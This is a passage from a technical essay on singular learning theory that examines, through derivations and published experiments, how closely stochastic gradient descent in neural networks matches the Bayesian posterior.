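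With several parameters, a single learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Suppose the gradient noise has variance 1 in one direction and 9 in another. In Mandt and colleagues' analysis, the best single learning rate is inversely proportional to the average noise variance, which is 5 here. SGD's variance is then a fifth of the posterior's in the first direction and 1.8 times the posterior's in the second. Setting a separate step size for each direction, using the inverse of the noise covariance C, would give the exact posterior, but the resources this takes grow with the square of the number of parameters.

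When Mandt and colleagues ran a linear regression on wine-quality data, the covariance of SGD's path closely matched the formula's prediction. They also showed that the path could come close to the exact posterior in linear and logistic regression. These models are regular or nearly regular, so the quadratic assumption is reasonable for them.

Singular models violate that assumption. At a typical optimum, the loss has no curvature in at least one direction, so A is not positive definite. If the noise persists in that direction, the formula gives an infinite variance, which means SGD drifts along the flat direction without settling. If the noise vanishes too, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and doesn't determine the variance. The posterior isn't Gaussian in either case.

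The analysis by Mandt and colleagues is also local. It applies to the final phase, when SGD bounces around a minimum, and not to the early search phase, when their assumptions often fail and it is hard to say anything general. Once SGD has settled in a deep minimum, the time it needs to escape typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. But in a Bayesian phase transition, probability shifts from one region to another regardless of the barrier between them. A good match between SGD and the posterior around one minimum therefore does not show that SGD will move to another region when the posterior does.

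In *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, Khan and Rue (2021) derive gradient descent by simplifying Bayesian inference. They look for the distribution over parameters that minimises the average loss minus the entropy, a measure of spread. With no restriction on the distribution, the solution is the posterior. If they allow only Gaussians of a fixed width, the problem reduces to moving the centre m downhill on the loss averaged over the Gaussian. Replacing that average with the loss at m gives ordinary gradient descent.

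That last replacement matters for singular models. For the crossed-axes loss w1²w2², the average over a Gaussian with centre (m1, m2) and variance s² in each direction is (m1² + s²)(m2² + s²), which has its only minimum at the origin. The loss at the centre is m1²m2², which is zero along both axes. Minimising the averaged loss therefore moves the centre towards the singular point, and the replacement removes this effect. Khan and Rue call non-Bayesian solutions "crude approximations" of Bayesian ones, but they don't claim that the derivation explains why the algorithms work well. Their rule has mainly helped people design algorithms. For example, *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) uses it to generalise a method for reducing the noise in stochastic gradients.

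### A drift towards singular points

Martin Larsson wanted to know why stochastic training seems to favour singular solutions, as experiments by Chen and colleagues and others suggest. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) keeps the Langevin equation but drops the quadratic assumption, so the loss V can be any nonnegative analytic function that reaches zero somewhere. The path starts on the set where V = 0. Because β is very large, the path stays close to that set but can still move along it.

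To apply this to training, Larsson sets β = 1/η, where η is the learning rate. One unit of time in the equation then corresponds to 1/η² training steps, so the motion he studies is slow. It begins after the loss has reached its minimum and takes on the order of ten thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01, or a million at 0.001.

The optimal set of the earlier example, V = x1⁴x2², has two different local learning coefficients. Away from the origin, the coefficient is 1/2 on the x1-axis and 1/4 on the x2-axis, so the x2-axis is more degenerate.

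Suppose the path starts on the x1-axis at x1 = 1. The steep walls of the valley make x2 fluctuate rapidly around zero, while x1 changes slowly. For a given x1, the fluctuations of x2 follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2βx1⁴), and the average of βV is 1/2 wherever the path is on the axis. The slope of V in the x1 direction is 4V/x1. Multiplying by −β and averaging gives a push of −4 × ½ ÷ x1, so

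dx1 ≈ −(2/x1) dt + √2 dB

The push points towards the origin and grows without limit as x1 shrinks. It arises because the loss has no slope on the axis, but random noise keeps moving the path slightly off it, where the loss slopes down towards smaller x1.

In this equation, the push lowers x1² by 4 per unit of time and the shaking raises it by 2, so x1² falls by 2 per unit of time on average. A path that starts at x1 = 1 therefore takes half a unit of time on average to reach the origin. If the noise is as strong as in the equation, that is about 5,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 at 0.001.

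At the origin, the path meets the x2-axis and cannot go back along the x1-axis. The same calculation for the x2-axis gives an average βV of 1/4 and a push of only −1/(2x2), which is too weak to hold the path at the origin, so the path wanders back and forth along the x2-axis. It stays on that axis because it has far more room there. At β = 10,000 and a distance of one from the origin, the path fluctuates over a width of roughly 0.1 around the x2-axis, compared with 0.01 around the x1-axis.

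The average of βV equals the local learning coefficient, λ, on both axes. Researchers use the same relation to estimate λ from the average rise in loss around a trained solution. In this example, λ also controls how the learner moves, because the size of the push depends on it.

For the crossed axes, V = x1²x2², the coefficient is 1/2 everywhere, but the multiplicity m is 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere. The push on each axis is then −1/x, and Larsson argues heuristically that the path should stop when it hits the origin. The commenter on Erdil's post had asked for a mechanism of this kind.

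In his general result, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into strata, each containing the points with the same λ and m. An integral called the Dirichlet form determines how a diffusing particle moves. For each stratum, Larsson proves that this form, after rescaling, converges to a limiting form on the stratum as β grows. The limiting form defines a random motion that can leave the stratum only by entering a more singular one or by leaving the region under study. This suggests that a path moves through more and more singular strata and ends in the most singular one it can reach.

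The Bayesian posterior concentrates on the most singular solutions anywhere in the parameter space, but Larsson's path must move continuously through solutions with zero loss. The path can therefore reach only strata connected to its starting point, and it will miss the most singular solutions if they lie elsewhere. Both favour the same kind of solution, but they can select different ones.

Larsson says he has proved that the forms converge, but has not proved weak convergence, meaning convergence of the paths. He also says he hasn't rigorously joined the motions on separate strata into a single process. The method requires isotropic noise, meaning noise that is equally strong everywhere and in all directions. It also requires an analytic loss, which excludes many networks whose units have a kink at zero. The method does allow weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls all the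 weights towards zero.

A less technical gap is that Watanabe's theory uses the loss on the whole population and lets the number of samples grow, while Larsson uses the loss on one fixed dataset and lets the learning rate shrink. A large network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly in ways that fail on new data, so the most singular solutions for the dataset might not be the most singular for the population. Larsson calls connecting the two rigorously an interesting problem.

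Real learning rates don't shrink to zero either. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) points out that, at a fixed learning rate and batch size, SGD can't resolve differences in loss that are smaller than its noise. SGD can therefore treat a regular region as if it were singular. For example, the loss K = w1² + 0.000001·w2², with both parameters between −1 and 1, has a regular minimum with λ = 1. But if the noise hides differences below 0.0001, changes in w2 have no detectable effect, and the model behaves as if λ were 1/2. The relevant measure of degeneracy for SGD may thus be the volume of parameters whose loss is within the noise level of the minimum. λ describes how this volume scales only in the limit where the loss threshold goes to zero.

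### The effect of real gradient noise

Isotropic noise is the most doubtful of Larsson's assumptions, because the noise in SGD comes from the same data as the loss. He singles out noise whose covariance equals the Hessian of the loss as particularly interesting, but his method doesn't cover it. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies this type of noise in models with one or two parameters. For models linear in the input and analytic in the parameters, the post shows that the noise covariance near a critical point (where the loss has no slope) is proportional to the Hessian. The noise therefore disappears in the directions where the loss is flat.

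In one experiment, the loss had a sharp, regular minimum and a degenerate one. With a large enough learning rate, nearly all the runs that started near the sharp minimum crossed the barrier to the degenerate one, and the fraction that stayed fell exponentially. The posterior also concentrates at the degenerate minimum. But when both minima were degenerate, no run escaped from the less degenerate one, even with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

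Two further experiments used a line of optimal points that led to a more degenerate point at the origin, with no barrier in between. In the first, the loss curved upwards across the line, and SGD zigzagged along it to the origin. In the second, the loss was flat to second order both along and across the line. SGD got stuck as it approached the line, and its distance from the origin stayed constant. The posterior moved steadily towards the origin as the amount of data grew, while the SGD runs remained spread over the whole line.

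The same model can show both behaviours, depending on the gradient noise. Suppose it predicts y as w1²w2·x, where x has variance one and y is pure noise with variance one. The excess loss is then V = ½w1⁴w2², which is Larsson's example up to a constant factor. On the w1-axis, the gradient noise acts only on w2, and its variance is w1⁴, the same as the curvature in that direction. The variance and curvature cancel in Mandt and colleagues' formula, so w2 has variance η/(2S) regardless of w1. Under isotropic noise, w2 instead fluctuates more widely as w1 shrinks.

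With real gradient noise, averaging the slope of V over the fluctuations gives a push on w1 of −(η/S)·w1³, so each step moves w1 by about −(η²/S)·w1³. The push still points towards the more singular axis, but it weakens as w1 shrinks, whereas Larsson's push of −2/x1 becomes stronger. Each halving of the distance therefore takes four times as long as the one before, compared with a quarter as long on average under isotropic noise. If SGD starts on the w2-axis, the noise is zero and the parameters never move.

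So real gradient noise can push SGD towards the solutions that Bayesian learning favours and still keep it from reaching them in practice. But the noise is strongest where the loss is sharpest, and the post cites analyses in which this helps SGD leave sharp minima for flat ones exponentially faster than isotropic noise would.

These models are much simpler than neural networks. According to the post, nobody knows the precise conditions under which the noise is proportional to the Hessian in realistic networks, developers don't usually train large language models to convergence, and the critical points of such models tend to be saddles, from which the loss still falls in some directions. Neither Larsson's result nor the toy experiments directly cover that situation.

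### Diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compare training to diffusion through porous rock. Under Brownian motion, the distance from the starting point grows like the square root of time. In their experiments and in earlier work, a network's weights often travelled faster than this at first and more slowly later. Particles diffusing through porous rock slow down in a similar way, because they spend much of their time in side pockets. The paper models the region of low loss as the pores and uses λ to describe its shape.

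They need one more number, the spectral dimension d_s. The volume of parameter settings that SGD has reached after time t grows like t^(d_s/2). So λ describes how much low-loss volume there is, and d_s describes how quickly SGD spreads through it. A relation from the physics of porous media then gives the distance travelled:

R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

To find out where SGD ends up, they replace the details of the landscape with an average over some length scale ξ. A single number, the effective diffusion coefficient, then measures how freely the weights move:

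D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

If the process has a steady state, its density is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where L is the loss, γ is a friction constant and D is the diffusion coefficient. For m training samples, the likelihood is exp(−mL). When γ = 1, the steady-state density is therefore proportional to the likelihood raised to the power 1/(mD). This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior, and its temperature, mD, depends on the learning coefficient λ.

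For example, suppose d_s = 4 and ξ = 0.5. Then D is 1 in a region with λ = 4 and 2 in a region with λ = 6, so differences in loss count half as much in the second region. The direction of this correction depends on the choice of scale, because a higher λ would lower D if ξ were above one.

The derivation assumes batches large enough that noise in the gradient estimates does not dominate. It also treats D as constant within a region, which is reasonable where λ barely changes. But the steady-state formula then compares only solutions within one such region. It does not determine how SGD divides its runs between regions with different λ, which is the division at issue in Bayesian phase transitions.

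Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured the movement of the weights in small language models, in image classifiers, and in many simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. The final column of this table follows from the exponents they report:

| Model | λ | d_s | Exponent of time | Distance after ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
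| TinyLlama-15M (language) | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| ResNet18 (images) | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 1.01 times |

Brownian motion would have an exponent of 0.5 and cover 3.2 times the distance. The largest language model comes close to that, while the image classifier has almost stopped moving. A power law fits all these measurements well, with an r² of 0.98 or higher.

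The good fit supports the claim that late training is slow diffusion, but it is weaker evidence for the role of λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s from the observed distances and the estimated λ, using the formula that links the three, instead of measuring it separately, so this test could not have shown the formula to be wrong. They also predict that d_s never exceeds λ in late training, and the measurements agree. But because of how they calculated d_s, this only means that the exponent is at most 0.5, so the weights move no faster than Brownian motion. More independent support comes from the digit networks, where the average λ correlated strongly with the total distance the weights had travelled.

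Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the link to the posterior on two moons, a standard artificial dataset in which a classifier must separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained many identical networks with SGD and used SGLD to approximate the posterior for the same network. They then clustered the solutions and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of the posterior. SGD's solutions tended to have low λ, and SGD put more weight than the posterior on one cluster in particular. After they corrected the SGD shares with their tempering formula, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009. The divergence between an even split and a split of 57 to 43 is about the same.

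That is a close match, but they chose ξ = 0.5 after checking which scales brought the theoretical distribution closest to the observed one. A stricter test would fix ξ on one dataset and predict the shares on another. The SGLD benchmark also only approximates the posterior. SGLD follows noisy gradients, as SGD does, so both may miss the same remote solutions, and the comparison would not reveal this. The experiment shows that adjusting ξ can bring SGD into agreement with a nearby approximation to the posterior on a small problem.

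Hennick and De Baerdemacker think their result explains why Chris Mingard and colleagues found in earlier experiments that SGD and Bayesian sampling behave alike. On this view, SGD differs from the posterior because some good solutions are hard for it to reach. Larsson's path has a similar restriction, since it can only pass through connected solutions.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that a steady state exists. They note that errors in the training labels could keep the weights circulating indefinitely, in which case SGD would never settle into the distribution they derive. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, they limit the claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists". They exclude Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, because its spectral dimension can change during training. The derivation therefore does not yet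 apply to many of the best-known language models, whose developers used Adam or a close variant.

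## How close are trained networks to the Bayesian posterior in experiments?

Experiments can compare trained networks with the posterior even where no derivation applies, such as for networks trained with Adam. Computing the exact posterior of a useful network is infeasible, so researchers have either compared something coarser than parameters, such as predictions on test images, or used very small models.

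### How often SGD finds each function

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compared how often training ends at a particular function with the probability that Bayesian inference gives that function. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 examples. The paper defined a function as the list of labels that the trained network gave to 100 further images, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

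To estimate SGD's probabilities, the researchers trained a million copies of the network from random starting weights. They stopped each copy after its first pass through the data without a training error, then counted how often each function appeared. To estimate the Bayesian probabilities, they treated a very wide network with random weights as approximately a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. For squared-error loss, its posterior has an exact formula. They drew a million functions from that posterior and counted how often each one appeared.

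The two counts agreed closely. The samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the two estimates of a function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Both methods therefore concentrated on the same tiny fraction of the 10^30 possible functions.

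Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which models gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and vanishing learning rate. Only 65.8% of the SGD runs produced a function that appeared among ten million samples from this model. The Bayesian sample therefore matched real SGD more closely than this idealised version of gradient descent did.

However, the 913 functions are not separate tests. Errors on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole list of labels was close to the product of the probabilities for the single images. Ten images that could each get either of two labels are enough to produce 1,024 different lists. Much of the agreement may arise because SGD and Bayesian inference tend to make errors on the same few images.

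The correlation also appeared with Adam and three other optimisers, and with networks that classified clothing and one that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues call the remaining differences second-order, but they can be large enough to matter. With Adam and a cross-entropy loss, the error rate on the digits rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size increased from 32 to 512. The posterior doesn't depend on the batch size, so it can't explain this change.

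The agreement was much weaker when 20% of the training images had random labels. Functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The optimiser's average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian draws.

Mingard and colleagues explain both results by volume. The volume of parameter space that a function occupies determines its Bayesian probability, while SGD's probability of finding it depends on how many starting points lead to it. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, more starting points should also lead to functions with larger volumes, whatever the optimiser's details. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so those details matter more. This argument doesn't require SGD to reach a steady state. The runs in the main experiment stopped as soon as they fitted the training data, before the slow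 drift that Larsson describes would begin.

### Why matching functions is not enough

SGD and the posterior can agree on functions without agreeing on parameters. In the earlier model that predicts y as w1·w2·x, every point on the two axes gives the same function, y = 0. If SGD always stopped at (1, 0) while the posterior gathered around the origin, a comparison of functions would show a perfect match, even though SGD and the posterior would be in regions of different degeneracy.

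The experiment by Mingard and colleagues could not detect such a difference. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities directly to outputs, so it has no network weights to compare with those that SGD finds. In the cross-entropy experiments, the likelihood was one for functions that fitted all the training labels and zero for all others. The Bayesian ranking of the fitting functions therefore depended only on how much of the prior's volume each occupied, and not on the learning coefficient.

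The method is also hard to extend to a finer definition of a function. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed, so 200 images would take on the order of a trillion runs instead of a million.

### Sampling the posterior of larger networks

The Gaussian process only approximates the posterior of a real network. Sampling that posterior directly gave a less favourable result at first. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used a refined method related to SGLD to sample the posterior of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The samples' averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD.

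This is evidence that SGD was not sampling from the posterior. The cross-entropy of several networks' averaged predictions is never higher than the average of their separate cross-entropies. So if SGD's solutions were draws from the posterior, the posterior average should have done at least as well as a typical SGD network.

Wenzel and colleagues then raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, so at T = 1/10 each photograph counts ten times. Predictions improved significantly when T was below 1/10, and at T = 1/10,000 they were still better than those of the ordinary posterior and of SGD. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 1/100 and 1/5. Researchers call this improvement the cold posterior effect.

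In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact sampler. It simulates a particle sliding over the posterior landscape and computes every gradient on the full dataset, which removes batch noise. They ran it on 512 specialised processors, and for CIFAR-10 it took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data with ordinary SGD.

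They left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. Under these conditions, the ordinary posterior, at T = 1, predicted better than SGD. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with augmentation turned off, the cold posterior effect disappeared. One plausible reason is that augmentation gives the network more data than the standard likelihood counts, and a lower temperature partly corrects for this.

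Augmentation is only one possible cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect using each of the three factors in its title separately. Curation here means removing examples with ambiguous labels, which makes the remaining labels more reliable than the model assumes. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning the ordinary posterior fits the data too loosely.

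The cold posterior effect is therefore mainly evidence about how well the likelihood and prior suit the data. It doesn't rule out a match between SGD and some tempered posterior. A cold posterior has the same learning coefficients as the ordinary one, but its transitions come at smaller dataset sizes. In the earlier example of solutions A and B, counting every observation ten times would move the crossing from about 7,100 samples to about 710.

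Izmailov and colleagues also measured how often other methods predicted the same class for an image as the sampled posterior did. The first row of the table compares one run of the sampler, called a chain, with the other two. The last column shows agreement on photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with the sampled posterior | Agreement on corrupted images |
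|---|---|---|---|
| One Hamiltonian chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 72.0% |

The average of 50 SGD networks is the fairest comparison, because the posterior's prediction is also an average. On ordinary test images, the SGD average matched the sampled posterior fairly closely, disagreeing on 8.5% of them, while the chains disagreed with each other on 6.0%. On corrupted images the gap was wider, and the SGD average was more accurate than the Hamiltonian chain (77.0% against 70.9%). A match on ordinary test images, which is all that Mingard and colleagues measured, may therefore not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

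SGLD was about as far from the Hamiltonian samples as the SGD average was. On corrupted images, Izmailov and colleagues found that SGLD behaved more like the SGD average than like the Hamiltonian sampler. This weakens tests that use SGLD as the standard for the posterior, including the two-moons experiment by Hennick and De Baerdemacker.

Even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo may not have covered the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, so each chain gave nearly the full range of predictions. Most weights passed the same check, but some had very large ratios, so the chains were sampling different regions of parameter space. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) later reanalysed the samples and found that the chains differed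 by up to 8% in accuracy on some types of image corruption. The benchmark, the most compute-intensive of its time, therefore gives some evidence about the posterior's predictions but can't settle which parameters the posterior favours.

### Transitions in the posterior and in training

Chen and colleagues studied a six-input network small enough that regions of its parameter space can be compared. They looked for dynamical phase transitions, in which a training run moves from near one critical point of the loss to near another without passing near a third. On a plot of the loss, such a transition appears as a sharp drop between two plateaus.

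In one set of experiments, they trained on 1,000 data points and started SGD near a four-sided arrangement of the inputs, because runs from there tend to pass through several critical points. In another, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior for 100 data points. The plateaus in both sets matched critical points that they had already identified mathematically, and the same points dominate the posterior. But the transitions between these points did not always match:

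| Transition | In the posterior | In SGD runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon to hexagon | Observed between 600 and 700 data points | Not observed |
| Pentagon to pentagon with a constant output | Probable, from the free energy formula | Observed |
| Four-sided arrangement to pentagon | Probable, from the formula | Observed |
| Four transitions among four-sided arrangements | Probable, from the formula | Observed |
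| Two others among four-sided arrangements | Inconclusive | Observed |

In the pentagon with a constant output, the network always gives the average value, 1/12, for the input that the pentagon leaves out. This lowers the loss to 0.06180 and raises λ to 8.5. The hexagon has the same λ and a lower loss, so the two main terms of the free energy formula give it a lower free energy than this pentagon at every dataset size. SGD nevertheless moved to the pentagon with a constant output, and Chen and colleagues never saw it move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although 1,000 data points is past the crossing in the posterior. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

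"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior makes the same move at some dataset size. The hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that have no counterpart in training. All eight transitions in the paper's SGD runs lowered the loss and raised the estimated learning coefficient λ, as the hypothesis requires.

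The fall in loss is weak support, since training is meant to lower the loss. The rise in λ is more informative, but training dynamics might also explain it. Chen and colleagues cite analyses of networks with linear units that derive, without a posterior, how gradient descent passes from one saddle to the next as loss falls and complexity rises. The estimates of λ were also rough. Some were negative for the most degenerate points, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient, although Chen and colleagues consider the order of the estimates correct.

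In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé compared the spread of many SGD runs with the posterior after the same number of batches. They used models with only one or two parameters, whose landscapes the previous section described. Random starting points played the role of the prior, and each batch counted as new data. A large amount of data is equivalent to a low temperature.

The distribution of SGD runs differed from the posterior at any finite time, even in the experiments where SGD reached the most degenerate minimum. For the line of optimal points with curved sides, Corlouer and Macé conjecture that the two distributions would coincide if training went on forever. In the experiments where SGD got stuck, its end points did not match the low-temperature posterior.

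Whether SGD escaped also depended on factors that don't affect the posterior's preference for the more degenerate minimum. Even with a large learning rate, SGD left the starting minimum only if that minimum was sharp enough. Moving the minima further apart raised the barrier between them but made escape easier, because it also sharpened the starting minimum.

### Grokking

Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p. A network can memorise the answers in its training data or learn a general method that also works for pairs it has not seen. Networks often memorise first and generalise much later, quite suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

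Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that the memorising solution has a higher local learning coefficient (λ) than the general one. Since both fit the training data almost perfectly, the posterior would then favour the general solution. They trained a two-layer network that squares the input to each of its 1,024 hidden units, with p = 53 and 100 random starts, and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose, then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs increased sharply and training accuracy hardly changed.

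Their formulas are weaker evidence for the proposed order than this measurement. For this network, the memorisation formula gives a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100. The formula for a typical general solution gives 80,896, but the proposed order requires the general solution to have the lower λ. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the memorisation formula holds the hidden layer fixed, and λ could be higher for the whole network. Cullen and colleagues also note that the general solution may use fewer distinct hidden units than the network has. Its λ would fall below 27,100 if it used about 340 of the 1,024. But they don't count the distinct units in their trained networks, so the claim that the general solution is more degenerate depends mainly on the measured estimates of λ.

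The total curvature of the loss, a simpler measure, gave much of the same information. It also peaked before the network generalised and then fell. The two measures diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when curvature rose again while the estimated λ kept falling. Cullen and colleagues cite similar results for λ from a hackathon project by Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*. In the discussion of that project, one reader could not tell from the early estimates when generalisation began, and suspected that the falling training loss explained the changes in λ.

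Grokking also differs from the transitions that Chen and colleagues describe, in which λ rises as the loss falls. If the general solution fits at least as well as memorisation and has a lower λ, the main terms of the free energy formula favour it at every dataset size. A Bayesian transition could then explain the change only if smaller terms initially favoured memorisation. Cullen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating dataset size and training time separately. On their account, λ determines which solution the posterior favours, and the optimiser determines when the network reaches it. If they are right about λ, then during the long delay before generalisation, SGD has not yet reached the solution that the posterior favours.

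With some training settings, the disagreement between trained networks and the posterior may be permanent. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks on 3,225 of the 16,129 possible sums modulo 127. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.002, the networks learned a solution that generalised. At 0.005 they ended at solutions that did not generalise, such as memorisation. The data were the same in each case. The ordinary posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it can't have favoured both outcomes.

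A higher learning rate can act like a higher temperature, as Mandt and colleagues showed for SGD near a quadratic minimum. But a higher temperature gives the training examples less weight in the posterior, so it probably doesn't explain why a network memorises them. Tian attributes whether a network memorises or generalises to the local optima that the dataset creates, and finds that memorising and generalising optima may coexist when the amount of data is intermediate. Neither Tian nor Cullen and colleagues sampled the posterior in these experiments. Sampling it directly would show whether it favours the general solution at these dataset sizes.

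### Murfet's prediction

Murfet accepts that some of the direct links people might draw between Bayesian learning and SGD are false, but he expects the gap between the two to look less profound in time. He predicts that the posterior probabilities of regions of parameter space will govern the statistics of SGD runs to a significant degree. He says the work to establish this has yet to be done.

The prediction is about tendencies over many runs, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. SGD's failure to move from the pentagon to the hexagon counts against it in one small network, and Corlouer and Macé's stuck runs count against it in models far simpler than any useful network. Mingard and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they are about functions, while Murfet's claim is about regions of parameters.

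A direct test would need a network small enough to sample its posterior reliably. Experimenters would divide its parameter space into regions in advance, train many copies from starting weights drawn from the prior, and compare the fraction of runs that end in each region with that region's posterior probability. They could adjust the posterior with a single temperature, provided that they fitted it on one dataset and used the same value for the others.

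Murfet's phrase "to a significant degree" sets no threshold, so the experimenters would also have to choose one beforehand. The prediction would fail if, across many ordinary networks, the regions' shares of the posterior predicted where training ended little better than chance. It would also be seriously weakened if modest changes to the learning rate or batch size regularly reversed which regions most runs ended in, in ways that no change of temperature could reproduce. Tian's experiment may show such a reversal, but it involves a single task and uses Adam instead of plain SGD.

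## What does the theory leave unexplained even for an exact Bayesian learner?

If a learner could sample exactly from the posterior, the gap between SGD and Bayesian inference would no longer matter, and Watanabe's theorems would describe which solutions the learner favours in the limit of unlimited data. But those solutions might still be bad guesses about the world, and a real dataset might be far too small for the limit to be a useful approximation.

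### A polynomial learner with a bad bias

A large network can often fit images whose labels are random. It could therefore fit the correct labels in many ways that fail on new images, yet trained networks usually generalise well. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, who co-wrote Mingard and colleagues' study, argues that the theory doesn't explain why. He thinks SGD is similar enough to Bayesian sampling, so his criticism is about the Bayesian theory itself.

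His example is a Bayesian learner that fits polynomials of degree four with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ1x⁴ + θ2θ3x³ + θ4θ5θ6x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10x + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15

The learner has seen one data point, (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it exactly, and the constant function 1 is intuitively the simplest. To represent x⁴, the learner needs θ1 = 1 and at least one zero in each of the four products, while representing 1 takes five parameters that multiply to exactly one.

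The rules for sums and products give all five functions the same λ, although Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest because more directions leave it unchanged. If one of these functions is the truth and x varies, K behaves like a sum of five squares, one for the error in each coefficient of the polynomial. Each square contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2. The multiplicity m rises from 7 for the constant function to 11 for x⁴, because the optimal set for x⁴ has more crossings. The free energy formula subtracts (m − 1) log log n, so the learner still prefers x⁴, but less strongly than it would if x⁴ had a lower λ.

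We can check the direction of the bias by computing volumes. Suppose every parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2, and a function counts as matched if all five coefficients are within 0.01 of their targets. The prior then gives x⁴ about 51 times as much probability as the constant function. Both functions fit the data point, so observing it barely changes these odds.

λ itself can differ between true functions even in a model with only two parameters. One such model predicts y as θ1 + (1 + θ2³)x. If the truth is y = x, then θ2 must be near zero, where θ2³ is very flat, and λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the truth is y = 0, then θ2 must be near −1, where θ2³ is steep, and λ is 1. After 1,000 samples, the expected error is about 0.0007 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so this learner needs fewer samples to learn y = x, even though it is the more complicated function.

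Skalse concludes from his example that Watanabe's theorems can't explain why one Bayesian learner guesses better than another when data are scarce. Those guesses depend on the learner's prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting, and the theorems hold for good and bad maps alike. Skalse calls the theory's generalisation result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's prior.

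Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map, so the theory takes all three into account. He also called the λ/n formula a very satisfying answer for Bayesian learning. He is right about the map, but the formula accepts any map, so it doesn't identify which maps give a low λ to the functions we meet in the world. Skalse's argument relies only on that limitation.

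### Refinement cost and simplicity

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet replied that Skalse was comparing two different kinds of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant, so it is nearly a property of the function alone. The learning coefficient measures how many extra bits are needed to refine a solution within a given model.

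Murfet therefore saw nothing contradictory in a model that can refine x² easily but the constant zero only with great difficulty. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to data compression, but this connection too depends on the model. A low λ means that a short code can specify the parameters accurately enough, once sender and receiver have agreed on the model.

He also warned against reading λ as the size of a region. Suppose that the volume of parameters with K below ε is √ε in region A and 0.001·ε^(1/4) in region B. B has the lower λ, but its volume is smaller than A's until ε falls below 10⁻¹². If the two regions had equal losses, B would need about a trillion samples to overtake A in the posterior. The initial size of a region affects only the bounded remainder in the free energy formula, so it can matter a great deal with finite data but stops mattering in the limit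 of unlimited data.

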